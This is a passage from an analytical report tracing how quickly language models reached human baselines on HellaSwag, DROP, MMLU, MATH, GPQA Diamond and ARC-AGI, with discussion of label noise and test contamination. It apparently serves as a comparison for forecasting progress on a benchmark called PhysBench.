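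In July 2019, when the best GLUE score was above the human baseline, the best score on the diagnostic set was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six language researchers had averaged 0.80. Crowd workers later scored 0.77 on a two-label version, where the best SuperGLUE baseline scored 0.38, so the researchers' expertise does not explain the gap. The same generation of models was above human level on GLUE and about halfway to it on a stricter test of one of GLUE's skills.

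The people who built these benchmarks did not take scores above human level as proof of understanding. After models passed people on exact match in SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang described the systems as "still far from true language understanding". In *SuperGLUE*, Wang and colleagues wrote that much progress towards GLUE's goals remained to be made, but that GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for it. Nangia and Bowman, however, judged that BERT seemed "genuinely close to human performance" on GLUE when it had plenty of training examples.

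## HellaSwag and DROP: two language tests that began at half of human performance

DROP came out in March 2019 and HellaSwag in May, a few months after BERT. The best model started at just under half of the human score on both. Models passed the human score on HellaSwag after 41 months, but no recorded score on DROP has reached the human level more than seven years after its release.

In HellaSwag, a model reads the start of a description and picks the most plausible of four endings. In DROP, it reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question that requires some counting, sorting or arithmetic.

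| | HellaSwag | DROP | PhysBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best score | 47.3% | 47.0 F1 | 49.49% |
| Human baseline | 95.6% | 96.4 F1 | 95.87% |
| Score from guessing | 25% | 1.4 F1 | 25% |
| Start ratio | 49.5% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 31.6% | 48.0% | 34.6% |

HellaSwag is the closest match to PhysBench so far. On both tests, the error has to halve 3.6 times to reach the human level. DROP, where guessing scores close to zero, is a weaker match on the chance-corrected ratio.

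The human baselines for HellaSwag and DROP are both demanding. HellaSwag's is the majority vote of five crowd workers, and DROP's comes from Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), who answered 560 of the test questions themselves. PhysBench's baseline is only an average of individual scores.

### Wrong endings chosen to fool BERT

SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, used the same task, and BERT soon scored 86.7% on it, against 88% for people. The *HellaSwag* paper shows that BERT had mostly learned to tell human writing from machine writing. It still scored 74.8% when the researchers removed the start of each description and left only the four endings.

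HellaSwag therefore needed wrong endings that BERT could not spot by their style. The researchers produced them by adversarial filtering, a way of selecting wrong answers that a given model finds hard to reject:

1. They took passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The real continuation of each passage is the right answer.
2. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote many false continuations.
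3. They split the passages at random into two parts and trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from false ones.
4. In the other part, they replaced the false endings that BERT easily recognised with new ones.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with new splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
6. Crowd workers rated the endings, and the researchers replaced any false ending that seemed realistic.

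In one HellaSwag item, a woman is chasing a dog to give it a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In an item about driving, a wrong ending advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds. That ending is on topic and reads well, but anyone who knows what a red light is for will reject it.

This procedure is designed to lower the first score, and the researchers could partly choose by how much. On the WikiHow passages, filtering brought BERT down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. They chose two-sentence endings, which people still found easy. On the video captions, BERT fell to 25.5%, no better than guessing, but people scored only 60% until several rounds of human checking raised that to 94%.

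So the start ratio of 49.5% is a weaker measure of BERT's distance from human performance than it seems. The same model reached 98% of the human score on SWAG. But the filtering also hurt other models. The best system built on ELMo fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag.

### Thirty-eight points in two months, ten in three years

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who built HellaSwag, kept a dated leaderboard. The table adds scores from the paper that reported a model crossing human level and from OpenCodePapers' *Sentence Completion on HellaSwag*, which mixes results from the test set and a public validation set.

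| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large (Google) | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | 85.2% |
| June 2020 | DeBERTa++ | 93.0% |
| March 2021 | Unicorn | 93.9% |
| October 2022 | CompassMTL (Microsoft and Shanghai Jiao Tong University) | 95.9% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 95.3% |
| | Human baseline | 95.6% |

RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, gained 38 points in 67 days. The remaining ten points took another 39 months. Accuracy makes late progress look small, but progress also slowed when measured by the error rate. RoBERTa's gain halved the error 1.8 times, and the later gains halved it 1.9 times, about the same amount of progress over a much longer period.

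Scores probably jumped early partly because the researchers had selected incorrect endings that BERT in particular tended to misclassify, and a somewhat better model could rule out many of them.

The near-human threshold for HellaSwag is 90.8%. Models reached it 13 months after the benchmark's release if DeBERTa++ already had its score when its paper first appeared, and within 22 months otherwise. They took about two to three times as long to reach human level.

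*Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on 40 language datasets at once, with a label in front of each example to identify its dataset, and then trained it further on HellaSwag. On the validation questions, training on HellaSwag alone gave 95.1%, and adding 14 related datasets gave 96.1%. A combination of three such models scored 95.94% on the official test, where the previous best was 94.87%.

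Zhang and colleagues claim "human-parity" on HellaSwag and on a second test, where their model scored 92.8% and people scored 92.9%. Under the rule used here, only the HellaSwag result counts as a crossing.

CompassMTL beat the human baseline by only about 34 questions in 10,000, and GPT-4 missed it by about 30. Either difference could be chance. CompassMTL's score is missing from the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept, because Zhang and colleagues submitted to a different one, run by the Allen Institute for AI. A forecaster who used only the first leaderboard would find GPT-4 at the top, just below people, and no model at human level when submissions closed in November 2024, 66 months after HellaSwag's release.

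CompassMTL had trained on thousands of HellaSwag questions, while GPT-4 saw ten examples in its prompt. General-purpose models like GPT-4 are the better comparison for PhysBench, because its starting score comes from GPT-4o. These models took longer to reach the human baseline. GPT-3 scored 79.3% in May 2020. On LLM Stats's *HellaSwag* list, which collects published results, the best general model is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 95.4%, still below the human baseline. LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* list has scores of up to 96.4% with ten examples, recorded in March 2026, but gives little detail on how they were measured. General models therefore probably passed the human baseline after March 2023, at least 46 months after HellaSwag's release.

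### Questions that need counting and subtraction

DROP contains 96,567 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of them on American football games or history. The crowd workers who wrote the questions could submit only those that BiDAF, an older reading model, got wrong. Like HellaSwag's filtering, this made the test harder for the models of the time.

In one DROP passage, Matt Prater kicks one field goal for Denver, from 43 yards, and John Kasay kicks three for Carolina, from 39, 44 and 42 yards. The question is which kicker kicked the most field goals. To answer it, a reader has to find all four kicks, match each to a player, and count each player's total. The correct answer is Kasay, but the BiDAF model answered Prater.

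DROP uses the F1 metric, as SQuAD does, except that an answer with the wrong number scores zero no matter how many other words match.

SQuAD models answer by copying a phrase from the paragraph, but 45% of DROP's training questions have no such phrase to copy. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 64.6% of the questions whose answer is a single phrase, but to only 14.5% of those whose answer is a number. Its overall F1 was 32.7, which is 33.9% of the human score and below the half-way band.

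Dua and colleagues then built NAQANet, a model with more ways to answer. It can copy from the question, give a count from 0 to 9, or calculate an answer by adding, subtracting or ignoring each number in the paragraph. If a painting estimated at $12 million sold for $16.3 million, it can compute 16.3 − 12 to get the difference of $4.3 million. NAQANet builds on QANet, which scored 28.4 on DROP. Adding only the arithmetic step raised that to 43.0, and the full model reached 47.0.

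DROP therefore starts inside the band only if we count the model its creators built for it, and part of the early gap came from a missing answer format that engineers could add quickly. By the end of August 2019, systems that combined BERT with similar arithmetic had reached 81.8, a gain of 35 points in six months.

### No recorded crossing on DROP

After that, progress slowed. HyperAI's *Question Answering On Drop Test* lists 88.4 for QDGAT, another system designed for this kind of question. General-purpose models started much lower. GPT-3 scored 36.5, followed by GPT-4 with 80.9 and Google's PaLM 2 with 85.0. The best of the 29 models on LLM Stats in May 2026 was DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, with 91.6. That is almost exactly the near-human threshold for DROP, which took 69 months to reach.

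The highest F1 that a model has clearly scored on DROP is 92.2, according to Wizwand, a website that gathers results from papers. Wizwand also lists 96.42 as the best result on DROP's test set, but that is probably the human baseline entered as a model's result, because it matches the human score in the original paper to the second decimal.

"More than 69 months" is the safer figure for DROP's crossing time, since it covers the period in which developers were still publishing record scores. Counting from March 2019 to October 2026 would raise the minimum to 91 months, but newer models might pass 96.4 if someone tested them. DeepSeek-V3 still led the LLM Stats list 17 months after its release, while models improved greatly on other tests, which suggests that the leading developers had largely stopped reporting DROP by early 2025.

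Some developers still use both tests. *Metis-1.6*'s technical report, *Think Twice* (2026), compares a range of models on them, but the highest scores are only 67.9 on DROP and 78.5% on HellaSwag. At that level the tests still distinguish between models, and nobody is using them to try to surpass human performance.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe what happened to DROP as typical. Models start below 50% on a new benchmark and level off at around 90% to 95%, then researchers attribute the remaining errors to label noise and move on to harder benchmarks. Researchers may therefore stop using PhysBench, or any other benchmark with a human baseline above 95%, before a model reaches human level.

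### Faulty questions at the top of the scale

Label noise explains part of the slow finish. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human annotators. Gemini flagged 8.0% of the questions as having more than one correct ending and 1.1% as having a wrong official answer. Another researcher had earlier checked 300 questions and found some kind of error in 36%.

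If each question in the 8.0% has two equally good endings and a solver picks one at random, the solver loses four points there and 1.1 on the wrong answers, for a score of 94.9%. This rough figure is close to the scores of people, GPT-4 and CompassMTL, so differences between them may have little to do with common sense.

GPT-4's results fit this. It scored 98.0% on the WikiHow questions, where people scored 96.5%, and 90.1% on the video-caption questions, where people scored 94.0%. Several endings are correct in 6.2% of the WikiHow questions and 11.7% of the video-caption questions.

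Other faults make HellaSwag easier. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one wrong ending is absurd, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". When Chizhov and colleagues removed the descriptions and kept only the endings, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored about 92% with the descriptions and 70% without them, while BERT had scored 47.3% with them. A model could therefore close almost half of the gap between BERT and people without reading the descriptions, which may be another reason why scores rose so fast at first.

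DROP has more faults that lower scores. Vendrow and colleagues gave 250 of its questions to several leading models and inspected each question that any model got wrong. They removed 41 as badly written and corrected the answers to six more, together 19% of the sample. The usual problem was a question so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer.

One example in the *DROP* paper has a fault of this kind. According to the paragraph, James Douglas married "before 1543" and succeeded to his father-in-law's title in 1553. The question is how many years passed between the two, and the official answer is 10. A careful reader can only conclude that it was more than 10, but any number except 10 would get no credit.

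If a model lost all credit on questions like the six mislabelled ones and a third of the credit on the badly written ones (a proportion chosen only for illustration), it would score about 92, close to the highest published scores. Dua and colleagues still averaged 96.4, but they had designed the test and knew the kind of answer the crowd workers tended to give. The 12 students who set the PhysBench baseline had no such advantage, and dataset errors there seem to affect only about 0.5% of the questions, so the last few points should be easier for models to get than they were on DROP.

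## MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects, 2020 to 2024

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of questions from school, university and professional exams, whereas HellaSwag and DROP test skills that most adults have. When MMLU came out in September 2020, the best model's score was just over half the estimated expert score. Models passed that estimate after 39 months with 32 attempts at each question, and after 45 months with only one.

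Students collected the 15,908 questions in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and every question has four options. An easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (the answer is 76). In a harder one, a buried explosive injures a salesman who ignored a no-trespassing sign, and the model must decide whether he can claim damages.

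SQuAD and HellaSwag came with thousands of training examples. MMLU supplies only five worked examples per subject for use in prompts, because it is meant to measure what models have already learned from text on the internet. Its scores over time therefore reflect the progress of general-purpose models, as PhysBench's do.

### An expert level that nobody measured

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance without giving experts the test. They used the 95th-percentile score among people who took the real exams behind the questions, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an educated guess. The combined estimate was 89.8%.

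Probably no single person could score 89.8% on MMLU. The figure represents the performance of a team of specialists, each near the top of their own field. PhysBench's human baseline is more modest and better founded, because people answered the benchmark's actual questions.

The only people known to have taken MMLU for the original paper were crowd workers without special training, who scored 34.5%, or 15% of the way from guessing to the estimated expert score. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper, so by the crowd-worker baseline, models were already above human level when MMLU was published.

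Accounts of MMLU usually start with GPT-3, whose score was 48.9% of the expert estimate. But UnifiedQA, a smaller model that had trained on other sets of questions, scored higher. It answered 48.9% of the questions correctly, which is 54.5% of the expert estimate. The start ratio is therefore 54.5%, or 36.9% after correcting for chance, close to PhysBench's 51.6% and 34.6%.

UnifiedQA was closer to human level on MMLU, though, than GPT-4o was on PhysBench, because the estimated error rate for experts on MMLU is much higher than the human error rate on PhysBench. UnifiedQA's error rate had to halve 2.3 times to reach human level, compared with 3.6 times for GPT-4o.

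### From GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The table gives each model's score and how it answered. "Five examples" means that the prompt contained five solved questions.

| Date | Model | Method | Score | Share of expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Five examples | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| September 2020 | UnifiedQA | No examples | 48.9% | 54.5% |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | Five examples | 60.0% | 66.8% |
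| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | Five examples | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Five examples | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L (Google) | Five examples | 78.4% | 87.3% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | Five examples | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 32 attempts | 90.04% | 100.3% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Five examples | 88.7% | 98.8% |
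| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Five examples, written reasoning | 90.4% | 100.7% |

Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure whether larger models alone would be enough. Specialised training had helped little on professional law. RoBERTa, the model that did so well on HellaSwag, scored 32.8% after they trained it on about 2,000 extra law questions. Further training on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised that only to 36.1%. They also worried that too little text exists about obscure subjects for a much larger model to learn from.

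General-purpose models improved anyway. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60.0% for Gopher. Three months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, a much smaller model trained on more text. That score already exceeded what forecasters in 2021 had expected for June 2023. A year after Chinchilla, GPT-4 scored almost 19 points higher. By 2024 it scored about 73% on professional law, twice the specialised RoBERTa's score.

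The rise was steadier than on HellaSwag, probably because nobody had selected MMLU's questions to fool a particular model. GPT-4 passed the near-human threshold of 85.3% after 30 months. Closing the remaining 3.4-point gap to the expert estimate took another 9 or 15 months, depending on how models were allowed to answer.

### How the prompt changes the crossing date

A prompt is the text a model receives, including the question. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes a few solved questions before the real one. These examples show the model what kind of answer to give, without retraining it. GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU with no examples and 43.9% with five.

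A prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before choosing an option. This helps most on questions that need several steps. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that a chain of thought raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 88.7% to 90.4% when the prompt includes five examples. The weaker Claude 3 Sonnet gains more, from 78.3% to 81.5%.

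Majority voting goes further by removing some accidental mistakes. A model can choose its words partly at random, so it may reason differently each time it sees the same question. Researchers can collect many attempts and take the most common answer.

Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives two scores for Gemini Ultra: 83.7% for one immediate answer after five examples, and 90.04% for a method that uses 32 attempts. Voting explains little of the difference. In Google's breakdown, the model scored 84.0% when it answered immediately and 85.0% when it reasoned 32 times and voted. The other five points came from choosing between the two methods for each question:

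1. The model reasons through the question 32 times.
2. If enough attempts agree, their answer counts. For example, 28 votes for B would normally settle the matter.
3. If the votes are split, say 12 for B, 11 for C and 9 for D, the model ignores them and gives the answer it finds most likely without reasoning.

Google chose the required level of agreement on a separate set of questions, so it did not tune the method on the test. The gain suggests that Gemini Ultra's reasoning was reliable when its attempts agreed, but often led to worse answers than no reasoning when they did not.

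When models gave one immediate answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored below GPT-4, which had scored 86.4% nine months earlier. GPT-4 reached 87.29% when Google tested it with 32 attempts per question. The claim that Gemini Ultra was the first model at expert level therefore depends on the test method. Its lead over the expert estimate was 0.24 points, about 34 of 14,042 questions, which chance alone could produce.

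| Rule for answering | First model above 89.8% | Date | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts, choosing between vote and immediate answer | Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 39 months |
| One attempt with written reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 45 months |
| One immediate answer | None by June 2024 (best 88.7%) | | More than 45 months |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to be the first model to pass 89.8% with a single attempt. Anthropic presents its score as a record, and every other model in Anthropic's comparison is below 89.8%. The date, 20 June 2024, is that of the model version.

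The crossing time is 39 months by the rule used for the other benchmarks. However, 45 months is more suitable for comparison with PhysBench, because its human participants gave one answer per question and most people who use a model do not ask it each question 32 times. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent evaluation, left out voting because it costs much more and may be impractical in many settings.

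The third row of the table soon became less relevant, because OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes a chain of thought without testers having to ask for one. *Special edition*, a newsletter by the commentator lifearchitect, lists MMLU scores of 90.8% for o1's preview version and 92.3% for the final one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects.

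### Faulty questions near the 90% line

MMLU's answer key is sometimes wrong, although the expert estimate assumes it is right. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts looked for each question's original source, then judged whether the question was clear, whether exactly one option was correct and whether the key named that option. Weighting the subjects by size, Gema, Leang and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed.

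| Type of fault | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Virology is the worst subject, with 57 flawed questions out of 100, followed by logical fallacies with 26 and college chemistry with 25. The answer key is wrong for 33 of the virology questions. Many of the chemistry faults arose when software copied questions from their source. Part of a long question could end up as option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which the question doesn't include.

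These faults can make a model's score in a subject much too low. GPT-4o scored 60% on the virology questions as published and 91% on the sound ones. But virology has only 166 questions, so it hardly affects the overall score. Professional law matters more, because it has 1,534 questions and 18% of those sampled were flawed. If that rate holds for the whole subject, law accounts for about 30% of all the faulty questions in MMLU.

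A perfect solver would score 93.5% with no credit on the flawed questions, or 96.8% with half credit on them. The expert estimate is below both figures, so models could exceed it without reproducing mistakes in the answer key. lifearchitect puts the ceiling at about 90%, but that is too low, because the same newsletter reports a score of 92.3% for o1.

The faults do affect the human side of the comparison, because the 89.8% comes largely from results on real exams, whose answer keys were presumably more accurate than MMLU's copy. If the experts had taken MMLU itself and scored 89.8% on the sound questions but only 25% on the flawed ones, by guessing, their overall score would be 85.6%. GPT-4 passed that in March 2023, 30 months after MMLU's release. If they got more than about 37% of the flawed questions right, GPT-4 would still fall short. We can't tell from the audit which is more likely,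 but with a fair human test, the crossing might well have come nine months before Gemini Ultra's result.

Label noise also makes scores near the top of the scale hard to interpret. Gema and colleagues note that some errors carried over into MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro leaderboard* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on 1 September 2026, with 92.38%, and the next four models were within 2.2 points.

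### Test questions in the training data

Faulty questions can make models look further from human level than they are. Contamination can make them look closer, because a model whose training data contains the test questions can recall an answer instead of working it out. As questions spread across the internet, scores can rise from year to year without any gain in ability. MMLU is exposed to this because all its questions came from public sources.

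Hendrycks and colleagues checked in 2020 whether GPT-3 had memorised questions. If it had, the questions' wording should have been unusually predictable to it, and its answers more accurate. Accuracy was instead lower in subjects with more predictable wording, with a correlation of −0.43 without examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. The researchers also noted that most of their sources kept questions and answers on separate pages. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the starting score.

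Estimates of contamination for later models vary widely. OpenAI checked 1,000 MMLU questions against GPT-4's training data, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that about 0.6% were contaminated. If that is right, contamination could have added at most 0.6 points to GPT-4's score.

However, searches for matching text can miss a lot. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes models that trained on reworded test questions and reached GPT-4's level on MMLU. Searches can also flag harmless text, because unrelated questions sometimes share the same answer options.

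*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives a much higher estimate. It checked 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% contaminated, which it estimates adds 3.0 to 5.4 points to accuracy, depending on the category. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is probably only six of nine questions, since 513 questions across 57 subjects averages nine each.

The same study reworded 100 questions so that they referred to their subject indirectly. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Some of this drop may be unrelated to memory, since an indirect question can be harder even for someone who has never seen the original.

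Other rewording tests support the same conclusion. *MMLU-CF* (2024) rephrased questions, shuffled the answer options and replaced some with "None of the other choices". These changes lowered GPT-4o's score more on MMLU than on a new test whose questions were not public. If they had only made the questions harder, both scores should have fallen by about the same amount. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024) also found that rewriting leaked questions lowers accuracy, with a noticeable drop after the first rewrite.

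*ConStat* (2024) tests whether a model does suspiciously well on a benchmark compared with similar material. It found no significant evidence that several models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families had memorised MMLU questions. The largest estimated excess among them was 2.65 points, for a Qwen model, and could be chance. But on HellaSwag it found a significant excess of about 8 points for one Qwen model.

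Google raised Gemini Ultra's HellaSwag score from 87.8% to 96.0%, just above the human baseline, with only a hundred extra training steps on web pages that matched the benchmark's training set. It reported the 87.8% in its main results and left out the higher score because that score reflected the training data more than the model.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment for the two models that passed the expert estimate on MMLU, but they passed it by such small margins that even mild contamination would matter. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score from one attempt rose by 4.0 points in 15 months if Claude could write out its reasoning, and by 2.3 points if it couldn't. At those rates, subtracting three points for contamination would delay the date when models passed the expert estimate by 11 to 20 months. This only illustrates how large the effect could be, because the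 2026 study tested other models.

### The physics questions

MMLU has three physics subjects. Conceptual physics covers topics such as gravity and sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a harder version of a common-sense test about everyday physical tasks. High school physics includes energy and fluid pressure, and college physics includes electromagnetism and special relativity.

In 2020, physics was among the subjects where GPT-3 scored close to guessing. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical and required calculation. GPT-3 averaged 36.7% across science, technology and mathematics, compared with 50.4% in the social sciences. UnifiedQA averaged 40.2% and 56.6%, respectively. The researchers suspected that the models learned facts more easily than procedures. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as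 3.

Physics scores then rose or held steady as models improved. Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher in only four subjects, none of them physics. Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the physics gains, since Gema and colleagues found faults in only 8 of the 300 physics questions they checked.

Physics had very little effect on when models passed the expert estimate. The three physics subjects contain 488 questions, 3.5% of the test. A model that guessed on all of them would lose at most about 2.6 points, which it could make up in other subjects. The questions are also entirely in writing, so a model can learn much of what it needs from textbooks and solved exercises. PhysBench questions are about what will happen in a particular picture or video, and the answers are seldom written down anywhere.

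## MATH, GPQA, ARC-AGI and OSWorld: crossings in the period of reasoning models

In September 2024, three months after a model first passed MMLU's estimate of expert performance with a single attempt, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model (one trained to write long chains of thought). The same day, o1 passed human experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and beat an olympiad medallist's score on MATH, a set of competition problems. Three months later, its successor, o3, passed the average person on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

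The last column of the table gives the crossing time, as a range or a limit where the date of entry into the band is uncertain.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | Entered the band | Crossing | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, weakest student | 40% | After March 2021 | By March 2024 | Under 36 |
| MATH, olympiad medallist | 90% | Before March 2024 | September 2024 | 6 to 42 |
| GPQA Diamond | Just under 70% | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 |
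| ARC-AGI-1, average person | 60.2% | By early 2024 | December 2024 | At least 8 |
| ARC-AGI-2, average person | 60% | By November 2025 | February 2026 | 3 to 9 |

OSWorld, a test of using a computer, is not in the table because its first scores were far below the band.

### MATH: a reluctant student and an olympiad medallist

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellows and six pairs of two colours. The model has to write the answer without being given options, so a guess is almost never right.

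The human baseline for MATH comes from six university students, who had an hour to solve 20 problems by hand. They averaged 72%. A computer science PhD student who does not like mathematics solved 8 problems, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, or 90%, and missed the other two only because of small arithmetic errors.

The best model in the original paper, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics, scored 6.9%. That is 17% of the weakest student's score and 8% of the medallist's, so the best MATH score started below half of human performance on either baseline.

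Models had passed the weakest student's score of 40% by March 2024. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic announced that month, scored 60.1%, and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet scored 43.1%. Since both scores are above 40%, an earlier model probably passed that level well before then. By June 2024 models had also passed the students' average. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* lists a score of 76.6% for GPT-4o. Models passed the medallist's 90% in September, when OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 with one attempt per problem.

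The medallist is the better comparison for PhysBench, whose human baseline is also above 90%. A baseline from 20 problems is crude, since each problem is worth five percentage points, but one more mistake would not have changed the crossing date. The medallist would then have scored 85%, and the preview version of o1 passed that score on the same day, with 85.5%.

In the last part of the rise on MATH, the error rate fell quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 60.3% in OpenAI's comparison and o1 scored 94.8%, so the error rate halved almost three times in four months. With Anthropic's higher figure for GPT-4o, it halved just over twice. On PhysBench, the error rate would have to halve 3.6 times to get from GPT-4o's score to human level.

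### GPQA Diamond: ten months to pass the experts

GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite having web access and spending over 30 minutes on average. Experts in the question's field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later judged faulty.

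Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The 65% expert score that Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives for this subset is actually the score on the full GPQA set. The original checkers' results can't serve as a baseline for Diamond, because it includes only questions they got right.

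OpenAI therefore recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, which gives a start ratio of 56% and a chance-corrected ratio of 31%. These ratios are close to PhysBench's 52% and 35%.

| Date | Model | Score with one attempt | Share of expert score |
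|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 39% | 56% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 50.4% | 72% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 53.6% | 77% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 59.4% | 85% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 73.3% | 105% |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 77.3% | 110% |

The crossing time of ten months is fairly robust to the choice of baseline. Against the experts' corrected 74% on the full set, o1 would still have crossed in September 2024. Against the uncorrected 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have crossed in June, after seven months, but only by taking the majority of 32 answers, which raised its score to 67.2%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at 2 to 3 points. o1 beat the experts by seven points, which is well outside that error.

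Ten months is still a poor guide to PhysBench. Experts get almost a third of the Diamond questions wrong, so GPT-4's error rate had to halve only once to match theirs. Models kept improving after the crossing, so GPQA also shows how long a larger reduction takes. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a February 2026 version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.45%. The error rate had halved 3.7 times in the 27 months since GPT-4, slightly more than it must to reach human level on PhysBench.

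Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. The top score on Artificial Analysis's list is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. Errors in the answer key evidently did not stop models from scoring well above the experts, perhaps because the Diamond selection removed most questions with doubtful answers.

The results by subject are uneven, as OpenAI's figures for one attempt show.

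| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

In chemistry and biology, o1 was still slightly below the experts' overall score, so its lead came from physics. The physics subset has no formal crossing date because there is no separate human score for it, but physicists would have needed more than 92.8% to stay ahead of o1. The best physics score in OpenAI's table had risen by 33 points in four months, on questions that require no visual input.

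### ARC-AGI-1: five years of puzzles

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that all objects fall to the bottom. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, cell by cell. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to test whether a program can learn something new from a few examples, without relying on knowledge it already has.

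Testers can give a model ARC-AGI's visual puzzles as lists of numbers, so a model can solve them without being able to interpret pictures. This makes ARC-AGI a weaker parallel to PhysBench than it seems.

Two testers originally scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later reported an average of 60.2% within two attempts for 946 crowd workers on the public evaluation puzzles. About a quarter of the workers left before finishing, and the average could be from 52.4% to 65.4% depending on how they would have done.

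*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) traces the progress of programs on the first version of the benchmark. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20%, and by early 2024 the best score was only about 34%. Programs therefore passed 30.1%, half of the crowd workers' average, between 2020 and early 2024. The top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76%, above the crowd workers' average.

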